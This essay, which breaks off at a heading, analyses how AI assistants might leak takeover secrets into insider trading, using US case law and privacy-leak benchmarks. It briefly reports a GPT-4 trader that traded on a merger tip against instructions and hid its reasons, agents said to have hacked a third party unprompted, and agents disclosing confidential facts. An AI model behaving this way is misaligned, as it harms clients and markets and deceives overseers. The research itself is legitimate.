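# When an AI assistant passes on material nonpublic information

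## Insider trading law and the assistants in question

Insider trading is buying or selling a company's shares, in breach of trust, while holding important information that isn't public. Lawyers call this information material nonpublic information, or MNPI. The standard example is a planned takeover. The target's shares jump when the news comes out, so anyone who bought them the day before makes a profit.

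People have always leaked material nonpublic information by talking and by leaving papers about, and AI assistants add another way. An assistant here means a program, built on a large language model, that reads documents, drafts text and answers questions, often for everyone in a firm or for the general public. One user can give it a confidential document, and weeks later a different user can get an answer that contains the secret. If the second user then buys shares, the events resemble an ordinary tip, except that perhaps nobody decided to give one. American insider trading law depends on what people decided, whom they deceived and what they owed one another, so almost every step of it is hard to apply when the information passes through an assistant.

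### Why the offense is a kind of fraud

No federal statute explicitly prohibits insider trading. *The Law of Insider Trading* (Bondi and Wheatley, 2023) traces the prohibition to a series of Supreme Court cases that applied general antifraud provisions to suspicious trades. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbids using "any manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in connection with buying or selling a security, in violation of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The SEC adopted the relevant rule, Rule 10b-5, in 1942. *Artificial Insider* (Manabat) repeats a legend that a handful of commissioners scribbled it in Philadelphia, where a wartime shortage of office space in Washington had sent them.

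The rule, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars three things in connection with a purchase or sale of securities: schemes to defraud, untrue or misleading statements of material fact, and any practice that operates as a fraud on any person. It does not mention insiders or secrets.

A lie to the seller plainly falls under those words. But someone who buys shares on an exchange usually tells the seller nothing, so the SEC and the courts had to decide when silence is deceptive. The SEC gave its answer in 1961 in *Cady, Roberts & Co.* A brokerage firm had sold a company's shares based on undisclosed information from one of the company's directors, who also worked for the brokerage. The SEC held that an insider who knows material facts must either disclose them before trading or not trade. Lawyers call this rule "disclose or abstain". In practice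 it nearly always means abstain, because an employee who announces the employer's secret merger in order to buy shares breaks a separate duty to keep it secret.

The SEC gave two reasons for the rule: insiders have a relationship with the company that gives them access to information meant only for corporate purposes, and it is unfair to exploit that information against people who cannot get it. If unfairness alone is enough, anyone with material nonpublic information must stay out of the market, however they got it, but if the relationship is required, the rule covers only people who have one. The federal appeals court in New York leaned toward the broader reading in *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), referring to "anyone in possession of material inside information".

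### Chiarella and the end of equal information

The U.S. Supreme Court chose between the two in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980). Chiarella worked as a "markup man" for a financial printer in New York and handled the announcements of five takeover bids. The bidders had replaced the companies' names with blanks or false names until the night of the final printing, but he worked out the targets from the rest of the text. He bought their shares, sold once the bids became public, and made a little over $30,000 in 14 months. A jury convicted him on 17 counts. The trial judge had told the jurors, in effect, that they could convict if Chiarella used MNPI while knowing that others in the market did not have it.

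The Supreme Court reversed Chiarella's conviction. Justice Powell wrote that section 10(b) is a catchall, "but what it catches must be fraud." The Court held that silence is fraud only when the silent party has a duty to speak, and that this duty comes from a relationship of trust between the parties to the trade. Chiarella was not an insider of the target companies and had never dealt with the people who sold him their shares. To uphold his conviction on this theory, the Court would have had to recognize a duty owed by every trader to every other, and it found no sign that Congress wanted one. Neither Congress nor the SEC had adopted "a parity-of-information rule", and Congress had expressly let a bidder buy up to 5% of its target before revealing its plans.

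Justice Blackmun, in dissent, would have barred trading by anyone with access to confidential material information that others cannot legally obtain. His rule would have made the AI cases much simpler. If someone got a secret out of an assistant, a court would need to ask little more than whether other investors could lawfully have got it too. The majority thought his standard was barely different from the one it had just rejected, and doubted that such a loose prohibition would give defendants fair notice.

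*Chiarella* confirmed the classical theory, under which a company's insiders may not trade its shares on its secrets because they owe a duty to the shareholders on the other side of the trade. Someone tipped by an insider can take on the insider's duty, under conditions the Court set out in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983). In *Chiarella*, the Court did not decide whether the defendant had defrauded the bidders, whose documents he had used, because the prosecution never put that theory to the jury. The Court accepted a theory of that kind, the misappropriation theory, in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), so a breach of duty to the information's source, the person or company it belongs to, can now also support a charge.

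Buying shares on a takeover secret learned from an AI assistant violates Rule 10b-5 only if someone broke a duty of trust. A prosecutor therefore has to show that the person who entered the secret, the person who obtained it, or a firm that built or ran the assistant broke that duty.

*When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a July 2026 memorandum by Michael, Griswold and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, lists five elements that must be proved: (1) a purchase or sale of securities, (2) on the basis of (3) MNPI, (4) in breach of a duty of trust or confidence, and (5) with scienter, the guilty state of mind that securities fraud requires. Because there must be a purchase or sale, someone who reads MNPI and decides to keep shares they already own commits no offense. Courts disagree about what "on the basis of" means. Some require proof that the trader used the information, while others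 require only that the trader knowingly possessed it. The SEC's Rule 10b5-1 takes the stricter line against traders, requiring only that they were aware of the information. A person who reads an assistant's answer about a takeover and buys shares that afternoon will usually be in legal difficulty under either standard.

### Material and nonpublic: the Calder example

Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information. That definition comes from a 1976 case about shareholder votes, and the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to Rule 10b-5 in *Basic v Levinson* (1988). Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, and then accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The defendants argued that merger talks are not material until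 the two sides agree in principle on price and structure, because talks so often fail.

The Court refused to draw the line there, because investors can understand that a deal may fall through and would still want to know about it. The materiality of an uncertain event depends on the probability that it will happen, balanced against its magnitude for the company. The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, lists some of the evidence a court can use. Board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations help show probability, while the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price help show magnitude. No single event short of closing the deal is necessary or sufficient for materiality.

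An invented case, used in the rest of this discussion, shows how the balance works. A lawyer is working on the purchase of a listed company, Calder. Its shares trade at $36, and the draft agreement sets a price of $50 a share. She gives the draft to an AI assistant, perhaps to check the definitions or summarize the closing conditions. Another person later asks the assistant about Calder, gets an answer that reveals the planned purchase, and buys 1,000 shares at $36. When the companies announce the deal, the price rises to $49, a dollar below the offer because the deal could still collapse. The buyer sells and makes $13,000.

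Suppose that on the day of the answer the deal had a 40% chance of going through, and that without it the shares would have stayed at $36. The premium is $14, so the information was worth

0.40 × $14 = $5.60 a share,

or about 16% of the market price. The Supreme Court set no numerical threshold, and judges do not decide these cases by multiplication, but it is hard to imagine a reasonable investor who would shrug at 16%. With a 5% chance the same sum gives 70 cents, about 2% of the price, and the lawyers would have something to argue about. A full draft agreement with a price in it suggests that the talks are well past that stage.

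The calculation applies to what the assistant said, which may be much less than what it was given. An answer that gives the price and the buyer's name is material on any view. A remark that Calder's industry is consolidating probably is not, even if the draft agreement prompted it. A suggestion that now would be a poor time to sell Calder, for example, falls between the two, and much would depend on whether the reader could tell that it was based on undisclosed information. Hiding the names may not help much, as the bidders in Chiarella found, and language models are good at matching a disguised company to its public description.

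Nonpublic is the simpler half of the definition, though it has edge cases. Michael and colleagues describe nonpublic information as information that has not been broadly disseminated. An investor's own observations of the public world count as public. In an example from Bondi and Wheatley, anyone may stand on a public road and count the trucks leaving a warehouse. Under what the trade calls the mosaic theory, investors may also combine individually immaterial pieces of information, some of them nonpublic, into a material conclusion. This defense may fail if any one piece is both material and nonpublic. Bondi and Wheatley also warn that a court may treat the pieces as one material whole if the investor knew that all of them came through a breach of duty. An assistant that searches thousands of files combines such pieces very quickly, and its user may not know which ones it used.

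### How an assistant comes to hold a secret

A language model produces its reply from its current input and its weights, the numerical settings that training has fixed. A secret has to be in the input or the weights before it can appear in an answer, and it can get there in several ways.

The simplest way for material nonpublic information to reach an assistant is for the user to type, paste or upload it. The text then stays in the model's working input, called the context, for the length of the conversation. The company running the service may keep a log afterward, but the model does not carry the text into the next conversation unless another part of the system puts it back.

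Retrieval is one such part. When someone asks a question, a search program finds passages that seem relevant in a store of documents and adds them to the context, which the model uses to write its answer. The person asking may never have opened those documents or known they existed. Unless the search program checks who is asking, the answer may include information that person isn't allowed to see. Michael and colleagues warn of "cross-deal contamination", in which AI agents load data from several live deals into a shared knowledge base, and confidential material from one workspace turns up in another.

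Persistent memory works the same way but draws on a different store. The assistant writes short notes during one conversation ("user is working on the Calder purchase"), and the system inserts them into later ones. The notes usually belong to an account, which more than one person may use.

Many assistants can also connect to a user's email, calendar and files, where they may find secret information that nobody chose to give them. Some of these systems are agents, which take a series of actions toward a goal with little supervision, and those actions can include sending messages. Manabat recounts an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which models could read all of a fictional company's email and send messages without human approval. The researchers designed the test to provoke bad behavior, but an accidental leak requires only access to the information and the ability to reply.

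In the first stage of training, as Manabat describes it, a model processes enormous amounts of text and learns statistical patterns by trying to predict the next word. Developers then tune it on smaller sets of sample questions and answers, and on human judgments about which replies are better. If a provider, the company that develops the model or runs the service, includes users' conversations in its training data, a confidential draft can become one of the examples. Training adjusts the model's weights slightly in response to each example but doesn't store a separate copy of the document that someone could find and delete. Models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, though how often depends heavily on the circumstances. By contrast, a retrieved document, a memory note or an email is stored as text in a known place, where an administrator can find, restrict or erase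 it.

### Four ways to lose the Calder secret

In the bank variant, one assistant serves the bank's whole staff. The lawyer is on the team working on the purchase and puts the draft in the team's files. When a trader at the same bank asks the assistant for a view on Calder, it retrieves the draft, bypassing the bank's information barriers. Banks have long used these rules and systems to keep advisers and traders apart and stop MNPI in one part of a firm from reaching another.

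In the household variant, the lawyer and her partner share one account with persistent memory. She works on the draft on Tuesday. On Saturday he asks whether Calder would be a sensible buy, and the answer draws on a note from Tuesday.

In a recent human parallel, the SEC sued a New Jersey man accused of trading on secrets taken from his romantic partner, who worked for a firm that helped companies prepare their announcements (*Justin Jennings and Vortex Strategies LLC*, 2026). According to InvestmentNews' *SEC sues over $2.7 million in alleged insider trades from partner's laptop* (2026), the complaint alleges that she often left her work laptop unlocked at home, gave him the password and showed him how a database on it worked, after he said he was interested in coding. He allegedly traded ahead of eight announcements and made about $2.7 million. According to the complaint, she did not authorize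 him to use the laptop for the confidential files, and the SEC did not sue her. No court has ruled on the allegations. The lawyer's partner in the Calder example did less. He asked an everyday question on an account he was entitled to use, and it is far from clear whether he deceived anyone.

The lawyer and the person who receives the information are furthest apart in the training variant. The lawyer uses a consumer chatbot whose provider trains on users' conversations. A stranger later asks a newer version of the model about Calder, and it gives the $50 price. The stranger has no link to the lawyer, her client or the deal, and cannot easily tell whether the answer is a leaked fact, a guess or one of the false statements that language models sometimes make. It is also less clear in this variant whether the information is nonpublic. One could argue that it is public if the model would give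 the same answer to millions of users. But if only one person has asked, the market has not learned of the price and the shares have not moved, so the information is probably still nonpublic.

In the last variant, the lawyer lets an agent read and answer her email. An outside investor writes to ask whether she has heard anything about Calder, and the agent, which has the draft among its files, uses it to answer. This is the closest of the four to a traditional tip because the message goes out in the lawyer's name to a particular person who asked for it, although she may not know it was sent.

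In all four, how the classical theory applies depends on which side the lawyer works for. If Calder is her client, she is a kind of temporary insider and owes its shareholders a duty. If she acts for the buyer, her position toward those shareholders is roughly the same as Chiarella's, and a case would have to rest on a breach of the buyer's confidence instead.

### No decided case

Michael and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no reported case had addressed insider trading by or through an AI model. They think it more useful to ask whether people and firms have designed systems that foreseeably let MNPI influence trading than to ask whether a machine can commit the offense. A few months earlier, Manabat knew of no real-world example of insider trading caused by the behavior of a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its designers did not intend. He also found no statute or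 SEC rule on AI and insider trading. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew proposed rules on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology, which would have covered AI tools. Anderson (2026) calls the question of MNPI inside a model "still largely untouched by doctrine" in *SEC Virtu Deal Previews Risks Of Nonpublic Info In AI Models*.

Nothing reported by mid-November 2026 appears to have changed that. After OpenAI's agents hacked a third party without human instruction, Hall still asked, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, what might substitute for scienter if no person is behind a financial crime. The insider trading arrest in the legal news that month was a familiar kind of case. Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged a former employee of the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, Robert (2026) reported in *Former Cravath employee charged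 with insider trading*. The charges concern alleged misuse of information about clients' deals, including Paramount Skydance's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, according to Law360's *Ex-Cravath Staffer Charged With Insider Trading*.

Much of the legal writing on AI and insider trading addresses a different problem, a model that trades. Both Manabat and the Skadden lawyers cite an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, played a stock trader under pressure to perform, received a tip about a merger, traded on it against instructions and then hid its reasons. In the Calder example a person places the order, so a court can examine at least one human's state of mind. The difficulty is in how the secret reached that person, and the only precedents on that are cases about people.

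The lack of cases is weak evidence that such leaks do not happen. In the trading records, someone who bought Calder after a conversation with an assistant looks like any other lucky buyer. Investigators commonly start with a suspicious trade and look for a link between the trader and someone on the deal. In the training variant no such link exists, and any proof would be in a chat log.

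## How secrets enter an assistant and come out

A model with access to the Calder price leaks it by including it in an answer, or by including enough for somebody to work it out. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often this happens. Their standard tests, called benchmarks, use invented people and companies. Most judge a leak by contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting in which it was shared.

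### Retrieval

In the bank variant, checking what the trader was allowed to open would have kept the draft agreement out of the answer. Some assistants skip that check because they search through their own account, which has access to everything. Others check, but the permissions are wrong. Suppose someone at the bank shared the deal team's folder with the whole firm for an afternoon and forgot to undo it. Without an assistant, this might do no harm for months, since a trader would have to know that the folder existed and go looking for it. With an assistant, the trader only has to ask about Calder. Restrictions can also be lost when material is copied. If a member of the deal team asks for a summary of the draft and saves it in an open folder, the summary does not inherit the draft's restrictions unless someone has built the system to carry them over.

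An assistant with correct permissions can still leak secrets, because people are often allowed to read things that they may not pass on. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 125 tasks in which an employee asks an assistant to send something to a particular person. The assistant searches the employee's simulated email, chats, calendar and meeting notes, and normally finds four items that the recipient needs and four that the recipient should not get. The recipient is a superior, a subordinate, a peer, someone elsewhere in the organization or an outsider, with 25 tasks for each type of recipient.

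The nine models, the newest of which date from 2025, disclosed at least one forbidden item in 15.8% to 50.9% of tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate and Grok-3 the highest, but DeepSeek-R1 also passed on only 53% of what the recipients needed, against 95% for Grok-3. Across all models and directions, agents that conveyed more of the necessary items tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4. GPT-5, for example, was an exception, conveying more of the necessary material than Qwen-2.5 32B but leaking in fewer tasks (28% against 43%). So an assistant can be useful without being indiscreet, though the easiest way for a model to score well on discretion is to leave things out indiscriminately.

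Assistants leaked more often to superiors than to subordinates, and generally leaked less to outsiders than to colleagues. GPT-5 leaked in 42% of tasks addressed to a peer and 17% of those addressed to an outsider. This is only partly reassuring for a bank, because the trader on the other side of its information barrier is a colleague.

The wording of a request also affects how often an assistant leaks. When Fu and colleagues had the user ask GPT-5 to be thorough, leaks rose substantially, and when the user listed the relevant material in detail, the share of tasks with a leak nearly doubled. The second result is weaker than it looks, because the detailed request in the published example tells the assistant to mention that the recipient's promotion may be delayed. Part of the increase therefore comes from the assistant following instructions.

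### Memory carried into another conversation

In the household variant, the notes from Tuesday's work on the purchase agreement are still in the context on Saturday, even if Saturday's question is unrelated, so the model has to decide what to leave unsaid.

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) measured how well models make that decision. They invented ten people with about 147 remembered facts each, on matters such as health, money, legal trouble and relationships. Eight models then wrote messages on these people's behalf, for example to a landlord or a loan officer. Each model attempted every task five times, and a fact counted as leaked if the model stated it in full even once in a task where it did not belong. GPT-4o leaked the fewest facts, at 14.8%, and Qwen-3 32B leaked the most, at 69.1%. In one message, a model told a company's benefits office the case number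 of an employee's divorce.

The models usually recognized which area of life a message was about, but made mistakes about which facts within that area to share. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the financial facts the office needed and 14% of the financial facts it should have withheld. A lawyer's notes on a live deal would be similarly hard to sort, because the same few pages contain the closing date, which she may tell a printer, and the price, which she may not.

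GPT-5's results show how leaks add up with use. After one task it had leaked 0.1% of the facts, after 40 tasks 9.6%, and after five attempts at each of them 25.1%. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a model reveals a given fact with probability *p* each time it writes, and the occasions are independent, the chance that it has revealed the fact at least once after *n* occasions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

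If each message has a 1 in 200 chance of disclosing a secret, the chance of at least one disclosure in 200 messages is 63%. A lawyer who uses an assistant all day could reach 200 messages in a couple of weeks, and most deals stay secret for longer than that.

Tuning a model for helpfulness may raise the risk. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a tuned model that brings up an inheritance dispute in a visa application because it has overgeneralized the lesson that memory is useful.

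The household variant is harder than anything in these tests, because the models that Mireshghallah and colleagues examined were told who would receive each message. When the lawyer's partner uses her account, the assistant treats him as the lawyer, and its memory is meant to remind the lawyer of her own work. Better judgment would not help unless the model could also tell the two of them apart.

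### One assistant for a whole team

Firms increasingly give a team one assistant, or several that exchange messages and share notes. A fact that one user enters can then reach another user without anyone sending it. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 265 workplace scenarios in fields including information technology, healthcare and aviation. It labels every fact by whether the task calls for it and by which team members may properly know it. For example, someone scheduling a meeting needs to know that a colleague is busy from ten to eleven, but not that the colleague is seeing a doctor.

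One study compared three designs using eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both from September 2026. All the models had strict instructions to protect privacy. In the simplest design, one agent talks to everybody and can read everything. Its score for exposing restricted facts to the wrong users is 100% by definition, because all the users share the agent that holds the facts. In the other two designs, each user has a separate agent with only that user's information, and the agents consult one another either directly or through a coordinator. Between 10% and 34% of the restricted facts still reached the agent of a user who was not entitled to them.

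Claude Fable 5.1 gathered 99% of the facts its tasks required when it worked as a single agent with full access, but 68% when it had to ask other users' agents directly. Adding memory made up some of the difference but opened another route for leaks. GPT-5.6 Sol agents with both private notes and a common store completed more of the work and leaked less in their messages. However, overall exposure of restricted facts rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strict the privacy instruction was, because the agents wrote restricted facts into the common store, where every other agent could read them.

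The most worrying result for deal secrets is that GPT-5.6 Sol, in the single-agent design, most often misused facts that merely looked relevant to the decision. It wrongly used 43% of these, compared with 36% of the private details attached to a fact it needed and 0.2% of personal facts unconnected with the task. If someone asks whether to buy Calder, the price that another company is about to pay for it will look more relevant than anything else in the bank's files. The 43% and 36% figures cover facts that the agent had collected before it wrote its answer, so some might never have reached a reader.

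### Messages to outsiders

An agent that can send email can leak information nobody asked it for. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on AgentCIScope, a platform that simulates 11 applications, including Gmail, Google Docs, Slack and WhatsApp. In one case, a recruiter asks the agent to update a hiring manager about a candidate. While gathering material, the agent finds a background-check record and includes it in the update.

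The researchers ran 936 tasks on 12 agents, each of which paired a model with the software that lets it act. In a single run, the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. All 12 agents completed more than 90% of the tasks, so task completion did not distinguish the agents that leaked less from those that leaked more. The software made some difference, since Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in another program, OpenClaw.

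These rates are a poor guide to how often agents leak in ordinary office work. Guo and colleagues wrote the instructions to tempt the agents, for example by asking for a briefing that could be understood without any other document, and they kept only the tasks in which a separate test agent had already leaked. The comparison between kinds of information does carry over. On average, agents leaked credit card details in 17% of cases and booking details in 77%. They seem to guard information when they recognize its type as sensitive. A takeover price is just a number in a document, so agents might do little to protect it, although Guo and colleagues didn't test one.

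Most email exchanges run to more than one message, so in the email variant the investor could thank the agent and ask what else it had heard. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) extended the invented profiles from CIMemories to 4,410 pairings in which two AI agents, each with its own memories, talk to each other. The study used seven openly available models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. One model leaked about three times as much over six turns as in one, another leaked 1.4 times as much, and a third barely changed, so conversation length alone does not explain the leaking. For almost every model, leaking was worst in the first or second turn, so a firm that relied on cutting conversations short would fail to prevent much of it.

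The agents in those conversations were cooperating. Leaks are more likely when the questioner tries to extract a protected fact and adapts to each reply. Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) obtained such facts in up to 75% of conversations in *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*.

### Text remembered from training

Training is the slowest and least certain route for a secret. The provider has to train on the conversation containing the lawyer's draft, the model has to retain a passage from the draft, and somebody has to ask a question that makes the model reproduce it.

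In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had appeared in only one document. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and another group later found that models reproduce more of their training text when they are larger, when the text appeared many times in the training data, and when the prompt includes more of the words that preceded it.

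The effect of the prompt gives Calder some protection, because an investor who asks whether the shares are cheap does not begin by typing out the clause that precedes the price. Repetition increases the risk. If the lawyer pastes in every new version of the agreement, the training data may contain the same price clause 20 times, unless the provider removes near-duplicates. Providers need months to train and release a model, which lowers the risk because the companies may well have announced the deal by then. However, a bid that fails quietly could stay secret for much longer.

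Leaks of this kind are hard to confirm. In January 2023, Insider reported that a lawyer at Amazon had warned colleagues against giving ChatGPT confidential material, writing that she had already seen answers that closely matched existing material. But ChatGPT had been public for less than two months, so employees' conversations with it were an unlikely source. There seems to be no confirmed public case in which a company's secret passed from one user's chat, through training, into an answer to another user.

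### Secrets that no single document contains

Deal teams use code names, so the lawyer's files might never state that anyone is buying Calder. One conversation might mention that the client's board will vote on Project Heron on Thursday, another that Heron's head office is in a certain town, and a third that the Heron price is $50. An assistant with access to all three can combine them to infer the planned purchase, even though someone reviewing each conversation separately would have found little to restrict.

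*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, MemJoin, with 288 cases that follow this pattern. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment and, on another occasion, the code used to book it. Later the user comes across a directory showing that the code stands for a counseling program at a named clinic. Weeks afterward, the user asks for something ordinary, such as a packing list. The researchers checked whether the answer connected the person with the service, the place and the date. They ran six memory systems with the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and counted a case only if at least two of three answers gave the whole connection.

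The model did so in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. When it received the complete record of past conversations instead of selected memories, the rate was 22.9%. The memory systems leaked less overall, partly because they lost or failed to retrieve some of the pieces. But they also caused some new leaks. In 15 of the 40 cases where the model disclosed the information with the leakiest system, it had not done so with the full record.

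Much of the linking between records depended on shared names. When Yang and colleagues replaced the names and codes that linked the records in 207 cases, leaving the service, place and date visible, the disclosure rate in one memory system fell from 15.0% to 1.9%. A deal's code name is this kind of link, because the whole team must use it consistently. The models in this study were small and completed few of the tasks, so the rates may not hold for the assistants that banks buy, which are better at drawing inferences and perhaps also at withholding them.

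An answer can also give a secret away without containing any piece of it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them not to reveal it. All eight refused when asked directly. The researchers then gave the models unrelated, harmless tasks and trained a separate program to find statistical traces of the number in the answers. The program recovered two-digit numbers almost perfectly from the most affected models and, in the worst case, got every digit of a four-digit number right 82% of the time. One explanation is that a model avoids the number it is protecting, which leaves a gap that becomes visible over many answers.

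The Calder price has two digits, but a trader who only asks about the company would learn nothing this way. The method requires a program trained on the particular model, knowledge of the secret's length, and an instruction to the model that singles out the secret. Anyone who did all this could hardly claim to have found the price by accident.

### Why the rates are not interchangeable

Suppose an assistant holds ten secrets and writes 40 messages, none of which should contain any of them, but one message discloses one secret. The same behavior would get a different score on each of three measures. On the two that Fu and colleagues report, the assistant would score 0.25% (one disclosure out of 400 opportunities) and 2.5% (one message out of 40). On the measure that Mireshghallah and colleagues use, it would score 10%, because one of the ten secrets got out.

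| Test | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues (CI-Work) | Tasks in which the message disclosed at least one forbidden item | 15.8% to 50.9% of tasks |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues (CIMemories) | Facts stated in full at least once where they did not belong, over all tasks and five attempts | 14.8% to 69.1% of facts |
| Gupta and colleagues (PiSAs) | Restricted facts that reached the wrong user's agent in any of three runs | 10.2% to 33.6% of facts, with separate agents |
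| Guo and colleagues (AgentCIScope) | Tasks, picked because a test agent had leaked in them, in which a protected fact reached a forbidden recipient | 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks in one run |
| Sharma and colleagues (Loose Lips) | Forbidden facts stated in full anywhere in a conversation | Up to three times as many in six turns as in one |
| Yang and colleagues (MemJoin) | Cases in which at least two of three answers gave the whole hidden connection | 5.9% to 13.9% of cases |
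| Fairoze and colleagues | Secret numbers that a trained program recovered from harmless answers | 82% of four-digit numbers, for the leakiest model |

For a takeover, counting the secrets that leaked at least once is the most relevant measure, because a buyer needs to hear the price only once. But that measure would still miss many useful tips. CIMemories counts a fact as leaked only if the model states all of it explicitly, so a remark that Calder's shareholders should expect good news soon would not count. The automatic judge in CI-Work was also too lenient: when it disagreed with a majority of human reviewers, it had usually missed a disclosure that they noticed.

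### Leaks outside the laboratory

Real products have shown private material to the wrong people too. In March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. The company said the first message of a new conversation might also have been visible to someone else. If the lawyer had been using ChatGPT that day, a title like "Calder purchase agreement" would have been enough to reveal the deal to another user.

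In September 2024 the engineer Alex Bilzerian had a video call with a venture capital firm, which recorded it with Otter, an AI transcription service. Otter then automatically emailed him the transcript, including hours of conversation after he had left the call, in which the investors discussed confidential details of their business. The Washington Post, which reported the episode, wrote that he decided against the deal. This was close to the email variant because software sent the message without anyone at the firm deciding that he should have it.

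In July 2025 Fast Company reported that thousands of ChatGPT conversations were appearing in Google search results. Users had shared them by link and ticked a box that made them discoverable, in many cases probably without realizing what it did. OpenAI withdrew the option. In one conversation, a person who claimed to be a lawyer for an energy group asked how to get the lowest price in negotiations with an indigenous community that the group wanted to move off its land.

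None of the three is known to have led to a trade in listed shares. Bilzerian did act on what he read, but the investment he walked away from was private.

### Few market secrets and no trades

Very little of the information in the benchmarks would move a share price. The facts in CIMemories and Loose Lips concern private lives. Guo and colleagues chose protected facts from a fixed list of 39 types and checked them against seven privacy laws, none of which regulates securities trading. CI-Work is the most relevant. One of its nine categories of sensitive material includes board minutes and takeover targets, and another includes unpublished financial figures. But its overall rates combine these with personnel files and office gossip, so they don't show whether a model protects a takeover price better or worse than a colleague's medical appointment.

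The studies also have no human recipients, only names in a prompt or other AI models, so no one notices that an answer contains something valuable, wonders whether it is true, or places an order. A leak of the Calder price becomes a securities case only if a person places an order. Researchers could test that step fairly cheaply by putting a live deal in the files of a simulated bank, giving volunteers play money and an assistant to consult, and recording both the answers and the orders. None of these groups has done so.

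## Whose confidence is broken when an assistant speaks

When somebody buys Calder shares because of an assistant's answer, the purchase is fraud under the misappropriation theory only if the buyer secretly abused the trust of the information's source. The assistant is not a legal person and cannot owe loyalty to anyone or be sued, so a court would have to find a breach of trust by a person or company around it.

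Suppose from here on that the lawyer acts for the bidder, the company that wants to buy Calder. The secret then belongs to the bidder, and the classical theory does not apply. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar arrangement in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997).

### A partner who was not on the deal

In July 1988 the British company Grand Metropolitan hired the Minneapolis law firm Dorsey & Whitney for a planned takeover of Pillsbury, the American food company. James O'Hagan, a partner at the firm, did not work on the deal but found out about it. As Davis recounts in *The Misconceived Personal-Benefit Requirement of Insider Trading Law*, O'Hagan bought Pillsbury shares at $39 and options to buy more. The takeover announcement sent the price to nearly $60, and he made $4.3 million. Prosecutors alleged that he used the profits to hide earlier thefts from another client's trust fund.

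O'Hagan had no connection with the people who sold him the shares, so under *Chiarella* he had not defrauded them. An appeals court threw out his convictions, but the Supreme Court held that he had defrauded Grand Metropolitan and his own firm. In the Court's words, someone who secretly trades on a principal's information "defrauds the principal of the exclusive use of that information."

O'Hagan deceived his firm and its client, Grand Metropolitan, by keeping up the appearance of a loyal lawyer while he bought Pillsbury shares. The Court called this "feigning fidelity". He never lied to Grand Metropolitan about the shares, but a client that shows its lawyers a takeover plan assumes they will use it only for their work on the takeover, and he let the firm and the client go on believing that.

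The fraud must also be connected with a purchase or sale of securities. The Court reasoned that O'Hagan completed the fraud when he traded, not when he learned the secret. Justice Thomas disagreed. The government had conceded that a person who embezzles money and buys shares with it does not commit securities fraud, and Thomas saw no difference between stolen money and stolen information, since a thief can also sell information or simply enjoy knowing it. Davis replies that a takeover secret gives an investor an advantage over others in the market, while stolen money does not.

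Because the offense depends on deception, a trader who gives an honest warning beforehand does not commit it. If O'Hagan had told both Grand Metropolitan and his firm that he was going to buy Pillsbury shares, he would not have violated section 10(b), although he might have broken state law on loyalty. Telling only one of them might not have been enough. Lawyers call a person who gives such a warning and then trades a "brazen fiduciary". The exception remains part of the law, but Davis thinks the Court was wrong to exempt such a person, because the agency rules it cited let agents act for themselves only if the principal consented, not merely if the principal had been warned.

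### What creates the duty

A lawyer's duty to a client is well established, but *O'Hagan* gave little guidance about other relationships. The SEC tried to clarify this in 2000 with Rule 10b5-2. Until then, a man who traded on information from his wife violated Rule 10b-5 if he had explicitly promised her to keep it secret, but not necessarily if she had only reasonably expected him to.

The rule, eCFR's *Duties of trust or confidence in misappropriation insider trading cases*, lists three circumstances, "among others", that create a duty. One is that a person "agrees to maintain information in confidence". Another is that two people have a "history, pattern, or practice of sharing confidences", so that the recipient knows, or should know, that the other expects secrecy. The last is that the information comes from a spouse, parent, child or sibling. The recipient can avoid a duty under this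 last category by proving that nobody agreed to keep the information secret and that, given how the two relatives usually treated confidences, the recipient had no reason to think the other expected secrecy.

Agreements matter most for AI companies, whose main link with their customers is a contract. But a promise to keep information secret may not include a promise not to use it. In 2009 a federal judge in Texas dismissed the SEC's case against the investor Mark Cuban, who allegedly agreed to keep a company's planned share offering confidential and then sold his stake. The judge held that liability also required an agreement not to trade. An appeals court revived the case in 2010 without settling the point, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013. A contract that limits how the recipient may use information therefore gives a prosecutor a stronger case than one that only forbids disclosing it.

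### The bank trader and the outside investor

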